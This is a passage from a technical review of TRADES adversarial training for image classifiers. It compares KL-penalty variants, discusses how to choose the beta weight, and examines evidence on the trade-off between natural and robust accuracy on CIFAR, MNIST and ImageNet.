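is the Fisher information matrix. Its largest eigenvalue measures how sharply the prediction changes in the most sensitive direction. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, found a median of 0.30 for TRADES and 0.14 for PGD training on CIFAR-10. Lower confidence may account for this. With two classes, the eigenvalue is $p(1-p)$ times the squared slope of the score difference. That factor is 0.21 at $p=0.7$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, so the same slope gives a value 21 times larger in the less confident network.

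A two-class example shows why confidence falls. Suppose the score difference in favour of the right class is $s$ on the clean image and $-0.5s$ after the attack, and training can change only the scale $s$. With cross-entropy alone, the loss keeps falling as $s$ grows, so confidence tends to 100%. With the KL term added, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 66% for beta 1 and 53% for beta 6.

Images whose predicted label the attack cannot change may also lose confidence. If the attack only halves the score difference $s$, both terms of the loss approach zero as $s$ grows, and at beta 1 training can keep increasing $s$. At beta 6 the loss has a local minimum at a confidence of about 73%, where gradient descent starting from small scores would stall.

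### Virtual adversarial training and logit pairing

Virtual adversarial training, which predates TRADES, penalises the same divergence from the clean prediction to the perturbed one. Miyato and colleagues developed it mainly to improve ordinary accuracy when few images have labels. Its attack approximates the top eigenvector of $F(x)$, usually with a single step, and scales it to an l2 budget. This weak attack suits the method's aim of smoothing predictions, but training against it gives little protection from a determined attacker.

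| | Virtual adversarial training | Adversarial logit pairing | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack raises | KL from the clean prediction | Cross-entropy with the label | KL from the clean prediction |
| Penalty | KL | l2 distance between scores | KL |
| The penalty also moves the clean prediction | No | Yes | Yes |

Logit pairing compares the scores before the softmax, so it weights perturbations differently from the KL term. Suppose an attack lowers the score difference between two classes from 10 to 5. The prediction hardly changes, and the KL divergence is 0.006. If another attack lowers the difference from 1 to −1, the predicted class changes and the divergence is 0.46. The squared change in the score difference, however, is 25 for the first attack and 4 for the second. Much of a penalty on scores therefore comes from images whose predicted class is not at risk.

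### Conflict between the two terms

Waseda and colleagues argue that the KL term is harmful because it pulls the clean prediction towards the attacked one, which is corrupted and therefore a bad target. They measured the angle between the gradients of the classification loss and the penalty. In TRADES, the two gradients opposed each other in many layers. With their simpler feature penalty, more than 40% of the network's parameters received opposing gradients.

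Opposing gradients are weak evidence of a fault, because at any minimum of a two-term loss the two terms' gradients are equal and opposite unless both are zero. The relevant test is whether removing the conflict improves the network.

Waseda and colleagues tried two changes, a stop-gradient and separate batch normalisation. The stop-gradient detaches the clean output inside the penalty, so the penalty moves only the attacked output. Separate batch normalisation gives clean and attacked images their own normalisation layers during training, because their internal statistics differ and a shared layer fits neither well. At test time the network uses only the layers trained on attacked images. The table gives natural accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

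| Changes | Feature penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.93% / 46.50% | 81.25% / 48.54% (original TRADES) |
| Stop-gradient only | 82.47% / 45.21% | 80.90% / 49.93% |
| Separate batch normalisation only | 84.35% / 47.96% | 82.13% / 48.97% |
| Both | 85.51% / 49.30% | 85.62% / 48.58% |

With the feature penalty, the stop-gradient alone raised the average gradient similarity from 0.06 to 0.68, yet both accuracies fell. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to the weaker penalty, which lets clean and attacked features move further apart, so that shared normalisation layers fit even worse. When they tested a trained network with the normalisation layers for clean images, natural accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

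Together, the two changes added 4.4 points of natural accuracy to TRADES. Robust accuracy rose by 0.04 points, or four images, which is a tie. The two versions also differed in other ways. The modified loss adds cross-entropy on the attacked images and reverses the order of the predictions in the KL divergence, while the TRADES baseline used the official default settings, which include the lower weight decay. Weight decay can't explain the gain in natural accuracy, since Pang and colleagues obtained 81.47% from TRADES with the higher value. They also obtained 49.14% under AutoAttack, so the modified loss may be slightly less robust than well-tuned TRADES.

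The full method, AR-AT (Asymmetric Representation-regularized Adversarial Training), penalises features in several layers and adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones. It raises natural accuracy substantially but lowers robustness on bigger networks. With a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, AR-AT reached 90.89% natural accuracy and 50.77% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it gained 14.9 points of natural accuracy and lost 2.7 points of robust accuracy. Averaging the weights during training lifted AR-AT above TRADES on both measures, but the TRADES baseline's weights were not averaged.

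Waseda and colleagues report that AR-AT uses less compute than TRADES, but it needs batch normalisation, so it can't be applied directly to transformers.

### KL as a weighted squared error

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, worked out exactly what the pull on the clean prediction consists of. Let $p$ and $q$ be the clean and attacked probabilities, and let $d_{jk}$ be the amount by which the attack lowers the score difference between classes $j$ and $k$. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the clean score of class $j$ is $\sum_k p_j p_k d_{jk}$, and with respect to the attacked score it is $q_j - p_j$. The following loss has the same gradients:

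$$\tfrac14 \sum_{j,k} p_j p_k\, d_{jk}^2 \;-\; \sum_j p_j \log q_j.$$

In the squared term, the weights $p_j p_k$ and the attacked scores are held constant, so this term changes only the clean prediction. In the cross-entropy term, $p$ is held constant, so this term changes only the attacked prediction. The KL loss and this two-term loss have different values but the same gradients. A stop-gradient on the clean prediction removes the squared term's gradient and leaves the cross-entropy term's gradient unchanged.

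In the earlier example, with a clean prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and an attacked one of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the squared term pushes the true class's clean score down with a gradient of 0.246. The pair of the true and second classes accounts for 84% of this gradient, because both classes are likely and the attack changed the difference between their scores most.

Where Waseda and colleagues would remove the squared term, Cui and colleagues repair it. They let it move the attacked scores as well, and they change its weights. The product $p_j p_k$ is tiny when the clean prediction is confident, and on a misclassified image it emphasises the wrong classes. In the 2023 version, the weights come from average predictions for each class instead of the prediction for the single image. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, revised in June 2026, separate that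 change from a simpler one, raising the product to the power 0.4. Their results on CIFAR-100 show what each step contributes:

| Loss | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form with the same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared term also moves the attacked scores | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Smoother weights added | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Smoother weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

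The losses in the top two rows should train identically, so the gap between them roughly shows the noise between runs. Letting the squared term move the attacked scores gained barely more than that gap. The smoother weights account for most of the improvement in robustness, and class averages mainly improve natural accuracy.

The smoother weights bring the loss closer to logit pairing. With a power of 1, the squared term matches KL, and with a power of 0 it becomes an unweighted squared distance between score differences. For a confident prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the weight on the top pair is 26 times smaller than the largest possible weight under KL, but only 3.7 times smaller at a power of 0.4. A moderate penalty on scores therefore seems to help, even though some of it is wasted on safe images.

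These gains hold under AutoAttack, where the 2023 loss beat TRADES by 0.8 to 1.7 points at every test budget from 2/255 to 12/255. The loss adds negligible overhead. The baseline was stronger than plain TRADES because it used adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. The loss has less to improve when the training recipe is already strong. In the cleanest comparison, Cui and colleagues took an existing training setup with 50 million generated images and replaced only the loss. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 38.83% to 39.18% and natural accuracy from 72.58% to 73.85%.

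Oddly, deleting the squared term and strengthening it both raise natural accuracy. Batch normalisation may partly explain this. Waseda and colleagues tested the stop-gradient with their feature penalty on four combinations of dataset and network. The stop-gradient raised natural accuracy by about 1 to 5 points when clean and attacked images had separate normalisation layers. With shared layers, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.3. Cui and colleagues' method does not depend on separate layers.

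### Squared error in place of KL

The argument that led Pang and colleagues to SCORE calls for a true distance in place of the KL divergence, but true distances trained poorly. In PGD training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the l1 distance reached at most 70.0% natural accuracy at any of three learning rates, and the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence at most 68.5%. KL reached 83.2%. Pang and colleagues blame the slow growth of a distance, which puts too little pressure on badly predicted images. Their theory also allows increasing convex functions of a distance, and the squared l2 distance between probabilities worked well:

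$$\mathrm{SE}(p, q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2.$$

Squared error grows with the difference between the clean and attacked predictions, but it can never exceed 2, whereas KL has no limit. If the attacked prediction in the example above worsened from (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), KL would rise about 14-fold and squared error about 6-fold. A few images with very large differences therefore have less influence on a batch under squared error.

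Pang and colleagues then compared squared error with KL in TRADES, using the same network, beta of 6 and 110-epoch schedule for both and averaging over five runs. They used a learning rate of 0.05 for squared error and 0.1 for KL.

| Loss in TRADES | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 81.47 ± 0.12% | 49.14 ± 0.16% |
| Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05% | 49.44 ± 0.35% |
| Squared error, loss values clipped at 0.3 | 83.75 ± 0.14% | 49.57 ± 0.28% |

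The gain of two points in natural accuracy is far larger than the variation between runs. The gain in robustness is small and, without clipping, could be noise. With a million generated images and a WRN-28-10, squared error at beta 4 reached 88.10% natural and 61.51% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for the published recipe it modified. The squared-error run lasted 400 epochs, half as long as that recipe, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement.

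### Both directions at once

A symmetric penalty also includes the KL divergence from the attacked prediction to the clean one. Each prediction then receives gradients from both a squared term and a cross-entropy term. Cui and colleagues tested a similar symmetry in the third row of their table, and it gained only about 0.2 points under AutoAttack.

*RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) gives the auxiliary KL direction about half the weight of the main one. It builds on fast single-step training and compares the predictions for an initial and a final perturbation of the same image. Another term keeps the final prediction close to the clean one. The formula for the main term puts the final prediction first, but Liu and Ojha call the initial prediction the target. PyTorch's KL function also takes the target second, so the main direction is probably the same as in TRADES, with the less damaged prediction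 as the target.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RegMix reached 57.46% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, 1.38 points above the single-step method it extends. Liu and Ojha also report an advantage under AutoAttack. Their baseline already has a squared-error penalty between the two perturbed predictions, and the experiment provides little evidence of what a second direction would add to TRADES with a ten-step attack.

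### Moving the KL divergence into the attack

Wei and colleagues remove the KL divergence from the weight update and use it only to find perturbations. In single point perturbation (SPP), they maximise the sum of cross-entropy and KL to find a perturbation, then train on the clean and perturbed images with ordinary cross-entropy. Structured confidence perturbation (SCP) takes one step along the sign of the top eigenvector of $F(x)$, much as virtual adversarial training does. Computing this eigenvector directly over 3,072 inputs would be slow, so they compute it from a matrix with one row per class. This requires one gradient per class, or 10 on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100.

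The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so an attack that steps along it may raise the true class's probability instead of lowering it.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, TRADES had 80.72% natural accuracy and 64.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, SPP had 81.90% and 70.15%, and SCP had 82.69% and 70.47%. But the test used an l2 budget of 0.5, while training used signed steps and a range of 8/255. These robust accuracies are not comparable with l-infinity results at 8/255, where the ranking might not hold.

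There is also reason to doubt that the KL divergence produced SPP's lead of almost 8 points over PGD training. On images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, the KL divergence nearly equals the cross-entropy, so adding it roughly doubles the objective, and an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient takes the same steps. The clean images in SPP's training batches, which PGD training normally leaves out, may matter more.

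### Which change to adopt

Squared error is the best default for someone already running TRADES. It needs a few changed lines and a lower learning rate, adds no computation, and has AutoAttack results over five runs, with training runs of equal length. It will probably raise natural accuracy by about two points and leave robustness unchanged or slightly better. On datasets with many classes, Cui and colleagues' smoother weights are worth trying, because their gain in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 was larger.

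The stop-gradient works best with separate batch normalisation. It suits users who would risk losing a point or more of robustness on a large network for better natural accuracy. Symmetric KL and the 2026 attacks need to be compared with a well-tuned TRADES baseline under l-infinity AutoAttack before they can replace it.

None of the modified losses that keep the TRADES framework beat its own baseline by more than about 1.6 points under AutoAttack. The higher weight decay gained more than that, so it makes sense to try it before changing the KL term.

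## Choosing beta and the accuracy that robustness costs

Raising beta lowers boundary error and usually raises natural error. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, increasing beta at small values improved robust accuracy with little loss of natural accuracy, but above about 3, each further point of robust accuracy meant losing more than a point of natural accuracy. The common default of 6 therefore favours robustness and does not suit every dataset or network.

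### What beta does at its extremes

At beta 0 the KL term disappears, and TRADES becomes ordinary training. As beta grows without limit, the penalty forces the network's prediction to stay the same throughout the perturbation budget. In the striped-line example, Zhang and colleagues give the Bayes classifier as the limit when beta approaches 0 and the constant classifier as the limit when beta approaches infinity.

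If beta is too large, a constant prediction can have a lower loss than a useful network. On CIFAR-10, assigning each class a probability of 0.1 on every image gives a cross-entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ and a KL term of zero, so the loss is 2.30 at any beta. Suppose a useful network has a clean cross-entropy of 0.5 and an average KL divergence of 0.1. Its loss is 1.1 at beta 6, but the constant prediction has a lower loss when beta is above about 18.

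A classifier can also bring the KL term to zero without being constant. If images of different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, a classifier can keep its prediction the same within the budget around each image and still classify every image correctly. No value of beta would then force a loss of accuracy. Whether training can find such a classifier is a large part of the dispute over how much accuracy must be given up for robustness.

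### The 2019 sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of beta from 0.1 to 5. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack at a budget of 0.031, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack. The table shows the natural and boundary errors calculated from seven of their results. The last two columns compare each row with the one above it.

| Beta | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Robust points gained per natural point lost | Attack rate at which the step pays |
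|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69% | 64.78% | 73.47% | | |
| 0.4 | 12.09% | 46.41% | 58.50% | 4.4 | 19% |
| 1 | 12.99% | 42.33% | 55.32% | 3.5 | 22% |
| 2 | 14.78% | 37.00% | 51.78% | 2.0 | 34% |
| 3 | 16.18% | 34.15% | 50.33% | 1.0 | 49% |
| 4 | 17.10% | 32.65% | 49.75% | 0.6 | 61% |
| 5 | 18.28% | 31.08% | 49.36% | 0.3 | 75% |

As beta rises from 1 to 5, natural accuracy falls by 5.29 points and robust accuracy rises by 5.96, or about 1.1 robust points gained for each natural point lost. This ratio drops steeply, from two between beta 1 and 2 to a third between beta 4 and 5. Robust accuracy rises by 0.39 points in that last step, which is close to the variation that Zhang and colleagues report at beta 5 (±0.33), so the gain may be noise.

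Whether a step is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker perturbs a share $q$ of the inputs, the expected error is

$$(1-q)R_{nat} + qR_{rob} = R_{nat} + qR_{bdy},$$

so boundary error deserves a weight equal to the attack rate. The last column of the table gives the rate above which each step lowers the expected error. Someone who expects attacks on half of all inputs should stop at beta 3. The rule counts all errors equally, and a successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake. If attackers perturb 1% of inputs and an error on one of those costs 100 times as much, the right weight on boundary error is again about one half.

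The weight $q$ never exceeds 1, while beta usually does, because $q$ multiplies the count of boundary errors and beta multiplies the KL divergence. Each changed prediction adds 1 to the count, but its KL divergence may be far below 1.

In the same sweep on MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising beta from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered natural accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. The model gained about 18 points of robust accuracy for each point of natural accuracy lost. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the loss is small because MNIST is an easier task.

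### Other networks and datasets

The trade-off between natural and robust accuracy under TRADES varies across datasets, and even within one dataset. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained networks with beta 1, 3 and 6 on several datasets and tested them with a 10-step PGD attack. The bottom four rows below are theirs, and the top two are from Zhang and colleagues. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes.

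| Dataset and network | Change in beta | Change in natural accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 to 5 | −5.29 | +5.96 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 1 to 6 | −3.72 | +7.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 2020 experiment | 1 to 6 | −0.50 | +4.92 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 to 6 | −3.35 | +2.23 |
| MNIST, smaller network | 1 to 6 | −1.72 | −2.92 |
| MNIST, larger network | 1 to 6 | +0.01 | +0.63 |

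On the smaller MNIST network, beta 6 lowered both natural and robust accuracy. Natural accuracy on the training images also fell, to 97.50%, almost the same as on the test images. The network underfit because it was too small to keep both terms of the loss low. When training and test accuracy fall together, lowering beta or enlarging the network should help.

The 2020 CIFAR-10 networks still classified about 99% of the training images correctly at beta 6, so overfitting probably determined their natural error on the test set more than beta did. On Restricted ImageNet, robust accuracy was 82.28% at beta 3. Doubling beta to 6 lowered natural accuracy by 1.83 points without improving robustness.

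### Where the defaults come from

The default beta of 6 comes from the 2019 paper. After their sweep, Zhang and colleagues recommended values from 1 to 10 and used either 1 or 6 in their remaining experiments. They did not explain why they chose 6, which is just outside the range they had tested. They ran the sweep on a ResNet-18, but their main CIFAR-10 results with a beta of 6 come from a much larger network.

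Later authors kept the value so that their results would be comparable. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), the paper on friendly adversarial training, used the same beta as TRADES for this reason. Teymourian and colleagues cite 6 as the recommended value for CIFAR-10 but use it in all their experiments. This reuse is weak evidence that 6 is the best value for a new dataset.

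The origin of 5, another value in current use, is less clear. It is the largest value in the 2019 sweep and the coefficient that Kozyra and Reinert use for MART, a related loss that treats misclassified images differently. However, a coefficient tuned for one loss need not suit another. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, train TRADES with beta 5 without giving a reason. The choice between 5 and 6 probably matters little on CIFAR-10, where the sweep is nearly flat by beta 5.

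### When to use another value

It makes sense to settle the rest of the training recipe before choosing beta. The higher weight decay that Pang and colleagues tested raised robust accuracy about as much as increasing beta from 2 to 5 did in the 2019 sweep, without the 3.5-point loss of natural accuracy that came with the larger beta.

Network size is a second reason to depart from the default beta, though not always in the same direction. The small MNIST network did best with a low beta. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) swept beta for a ResNet10 on CIFAR-10 and chose 9 because it gave the highest accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. That criterion ignores natural accuracy, so it tends to select high values. At beta 15, the ResNet10 had 72.80% natural and 44.80% robust accuracy. At beta 1, Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 had almost the same robust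 accuracy but 87.01% natural accuracy. The training recipes may differ, but the 14-point gap in natural accuracy suggests that using a larger network is better than raising beta.

The effect of beta also depends on the perturbation budget. For small perturbations, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the perturbation size. Halving the budget therefore cuts the KL term of a given network to about a quarter, so beta 6 has about the effect that beta 1.5 had at the original budget. This is only a rough guide within one dataset, since a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. The budget on Restricted ImageNet was less than a sixth of the CIFAR-10 budget, yet beta 6 was still too high.

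Accuracy on clean images can also overstate the cost of robust training. Mouton and colleagues trained networks on five medical image datasets at a budget of 4/255. On PathMNIST, TRADES lowered balanced accuracy (the average over classes) from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when they blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, the TRADES network averaged 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%. On OctMNIST, the corresponding figures were 60.90% and 27.72%. Robust training did better under such corruptions on four of the five datasets. A hospital whose scanner differs from the one used for the training data might therefore accept a larger beta even if it expects no attackers, though the study tested only artificial corruptions.

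For a new dataset, a reasonable procedure is to train at beta 1, 3 and 6, measure natural and boundary error on held-out images with a strong attack, and choose the value with the lowest $R_{nat} + qR_{bdy}$. If the best value is at either end of the range, the search should continue in that direction.

### Schedules that vary beta

Some training methods change beta during the run. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, start at beta 1 and raise it gradually to 6, to favour natural accuracy early and robustness later. A good reason to start low is that many clean predictions are wrong early in training, and the KL term ties the perturbed predictions to those wrong answers.

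Their experiments include no run with a constant beta, so they do not test this argument. The training also uses a single-step attack with a budget of only 3/255. Their six-layer network reached 87.03% natural accuracy and 21.77% under one of AutoAttack's component attacks, compared with 90.82% and 13.58% after ordinary training. A long phase at low beta may also be risky, since *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found signs of gradient masking in all ten of its CIFAR-100 runs at beta 1.

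The weight can also change during training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses a different penalty on MNIST and resets the penalty's weight at every update to keep the two terms of the loss at about the same scale. With fixed weights, natural accuracy had been 1–2% below that of the original network.

The same rule would be odd in TRADES because it would raise beta whenever the KL term shrank, giving robustness the most weight in networks whose predictions were already stable. For the three-class image in the worked example, with a cross-entropy of 0.357 and a KL divergence of 0.208, it would set beta to about 1.7.

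### The case that the cost is inherent

In the 2019 CIFAR-10 sweep, every network trained with beta above zero was less accurate on natural images than one trained normally. Tsipras and colleagues argue that this kind of loss may be unavoidable, and they construct a data distribution for which it is unavoidable.

In this example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting $y$. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time.

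An attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$, here 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. A classifier that relies on the average is then almost always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a natural error of at most $\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. With $p = 0.95$, a natural accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a natural accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

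The bound holds because the attack makes an input whose strong feature is right look exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that resists the attack on the first input must therefore misclassify the second. Such clean inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a natural error of 1% can get at most a fifth of them wrong. That means it can resist the attack on at most a fifth of the inputs whose strong feature is right, or 19% of all inputs.

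A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% natural accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. It gives up nearly five points of natural accuracy, and more training data cannot recover them because even the Bayes classifier for this distribution is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

Real images do seem to contain weak but useful features. Mouton and colleagues perturbed each medical training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. The images would look unchanged but mislabelled to a specialist, so only features that a tiny perturbation can flip match the new labels. A network trained on these images still scored 59.24% on the original PathMNIST test set, where guessing gives 11%. This supports the mechanism that Tsipras and colleagues propose, but it doesn't show that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because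 a better robust network might find other features to replace the fragile ones.

People recognise images accurately and are not fooled by tiny perturbations, which seems to count against a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks exploit brittle features that people ignore. They add that networks might depend on such features even if a perfect robust classifier exists. This is a large concession, since the loss of accuracy would then come from how networks learn and not from the task.

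### Limited data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to limited data. They show that adding correctly labelled, noise-free examples can raise natural error even when a perfect robust solution exists.

Their example is a linear regression with three unknown weights, whose true values are $(1, 0, \theta_3)$. The only training input, $(0,0,1)$, determines the third weight and leaves the other two free. The usual estimator picks the smallest weights that fit the data, $(0, 0, \theta_3)$. Adding the input $(1,1,0)$, with its correct output of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to $(0.5, 0.5, \theta_3)$. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second, which was correct, wrong.

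If the second input varies much more than the first, the new solution is worse overall. With variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$. One more example that separates the first two weights would eliminate the error.

Unlabelled inputs can help too, because they show how much each input varies. In the same example, a trainer could choose the fit that changes the original predictions least on typical inputs, which is about $(0.91, 0.09, \theta_3)$ and has a squared error of only 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues show that robust self-training works this way. The trainer trains an ordinary network, uses it to label extra images, and then trains a robust network on the original and newly labelled images. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that the resulting natural error is never higher than the ordinary estimator's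 and that robust error equals natural error.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 500,000 unlabelled images. Each table cell gives natural accuracy, then accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training method | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 0.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% / 45.8% | 91.8% / 58.5% |
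| TRADES | 84.0% / 55.4% | 89.7% / 63.1% |

The extra unlabelled images raised both the natural and the robust accuracy of TRADES, which no step in the 2019 CIFAR-10 sweep did. Natural error fell by 5.7 points and boundary error by 2.0, so most of the gain in robust accuracy came from better classification of clean images. The natural accuracy of TRADES was 11.2 points below that of ordinary training when both used only labelled images, and 6.7 points below when both also used the unlabelled images.

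The effect of robust training on natural accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network against rotations and shifts, without extra data, natural accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

The two groups report opposite trends as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 narrowed with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped natural accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and hurt it when data were plentiful. Both could be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent theoretical work by Min and others in which the gap first widens and then closes as data increase, provided the attacker is weak. If the attacker is strong enough to change the true label, a tradeoff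 persists in that work even with infinite data.

### Well-separated classes

Yang and colleagues, including the first author of the TRADES paper, measured whether images of different classes are close enough for robustness and accuracy to conflict. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the l-infinity norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget. The ratio was smallest on SVHN, where the distance was three times the budget after they excluded three duplicate or noisy images.

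Separation between classes is enough for a perfect robust classifier to exist. Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

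This answers Tsipras and colleagues, whose classes overlap because normal distributions are unbounded. Their theorem also requires a perturbation budget at least as large as the distance between the class means in each weak feature. But the proof is less helpful for training a network, because the classifier needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, not just to those in the training set. Separation in the l-infinity norm is also easy to achieve, since two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if a single colour value differs by 54 out of 255.

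If good classifiers exist, the cost must come from training. Yang and colleagues point to poor generalisation. At beta 6, their CIFAR-10 network had the following errors:

| Images | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1.07% | 7.70% | 8.77% |
| Test set | 15.54% | 35.88% | 51.42% |

The network was both accurate and robust on its training images, so it was large enough to be both. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, improved natural and robust accuracy on test images. On SVHN at beta 6, it raised natural accuracy from 91.83% to 93.46% and robust accuracy from 58.12% to 63.24%.

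On CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% but natural accuracy by only 0.23 points, to 84.69%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 93.87% natural accuracy. Better generalisation may eventually close the nine-point gap that remained with dropout.

### The definition of robustness

In their paper on SCORE, Pang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the usual definition of robust error, which favors a network that is smoother than the true label probabilities.

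Changing beta doesn't avoid this problem. If $D$ is a true distance between predictions and beta is at least 1, their third theorem states that

$$R_{PGD} \le R_{TRADES} \le (1+2\beta)\,R_{PGD},$$

where $R_{PGD}$ and $R_{TRADES}$ are the two training losses with $D$ in place of the KL divergence. The left inequality holds because the distance from the true probabilities to the perturbed prediction is at most the distance to the clean prediction plus the distance from there to the perturbed one. The same argument in reverse gives the right inequality. At beta 6 the factor is 13, so the two losses can differ a great deal. But neither can reach zero unless the other does, and neither can reach zero if the true probabilities vary within the budget.

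How much this explains depends on how much the true probabilities vary within 8/255 of an image, which nobody can measure directly. The distances Yang and colleagues measured suggest that few CIFAR-10 images change class within that range, although the probabilities for a blurry image could still shift a little. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* also treats label uncertainty as a limit on the robustness a network can reach.

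Based on their theory, Pang and colleagues replaced KL with squared error, which raised the natural accuracy of TRADES by two points. The total drop in natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 is several times larger, so the definition of robust error probably accounts for only a small part of it.

### The size of the cost in 2026

Papers on robust training usually report the robust network's natural accuracy but not that of an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the two for 186 robust models from RobustBench, trained with many different methods. The architecture-matched gap is the difference in natural accuracy between each robust model and an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The last column includes only pairs with the same design.

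| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean natural accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Architecture-matched gap | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

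The matched gaps, from 3.5 to 17.5 points, are a better estimate of the accuracy lost to robust training than the gap to the best ordinary model, which also includes differences in architecture and training data. Only two robust models beat their matched baseline, both by 0.4 points. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain because only 10 of its 38 models have an exact match.

These gaps may understate the accuracy lost to robust training, because some robust models trained on extra images that their baselines did not use, and because Bunzel chose the original published weights for ImageNet over newer ones from improved recipes. The comparison also stops with RobustBench models from 2024. The paper's tables are more reliable than one figure caption, which puts no CIFAR-10 model above 64% natural accuracy.

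The loss of natural accuracy has shrunk over time on ImageNet, where the mean natural accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 86.99% to 91.42% over the same years, after a dip to 84.56% in 2020. More robust models do not lose more natural accuracy, either. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 points on average, half the average gap for all 98 robust models.

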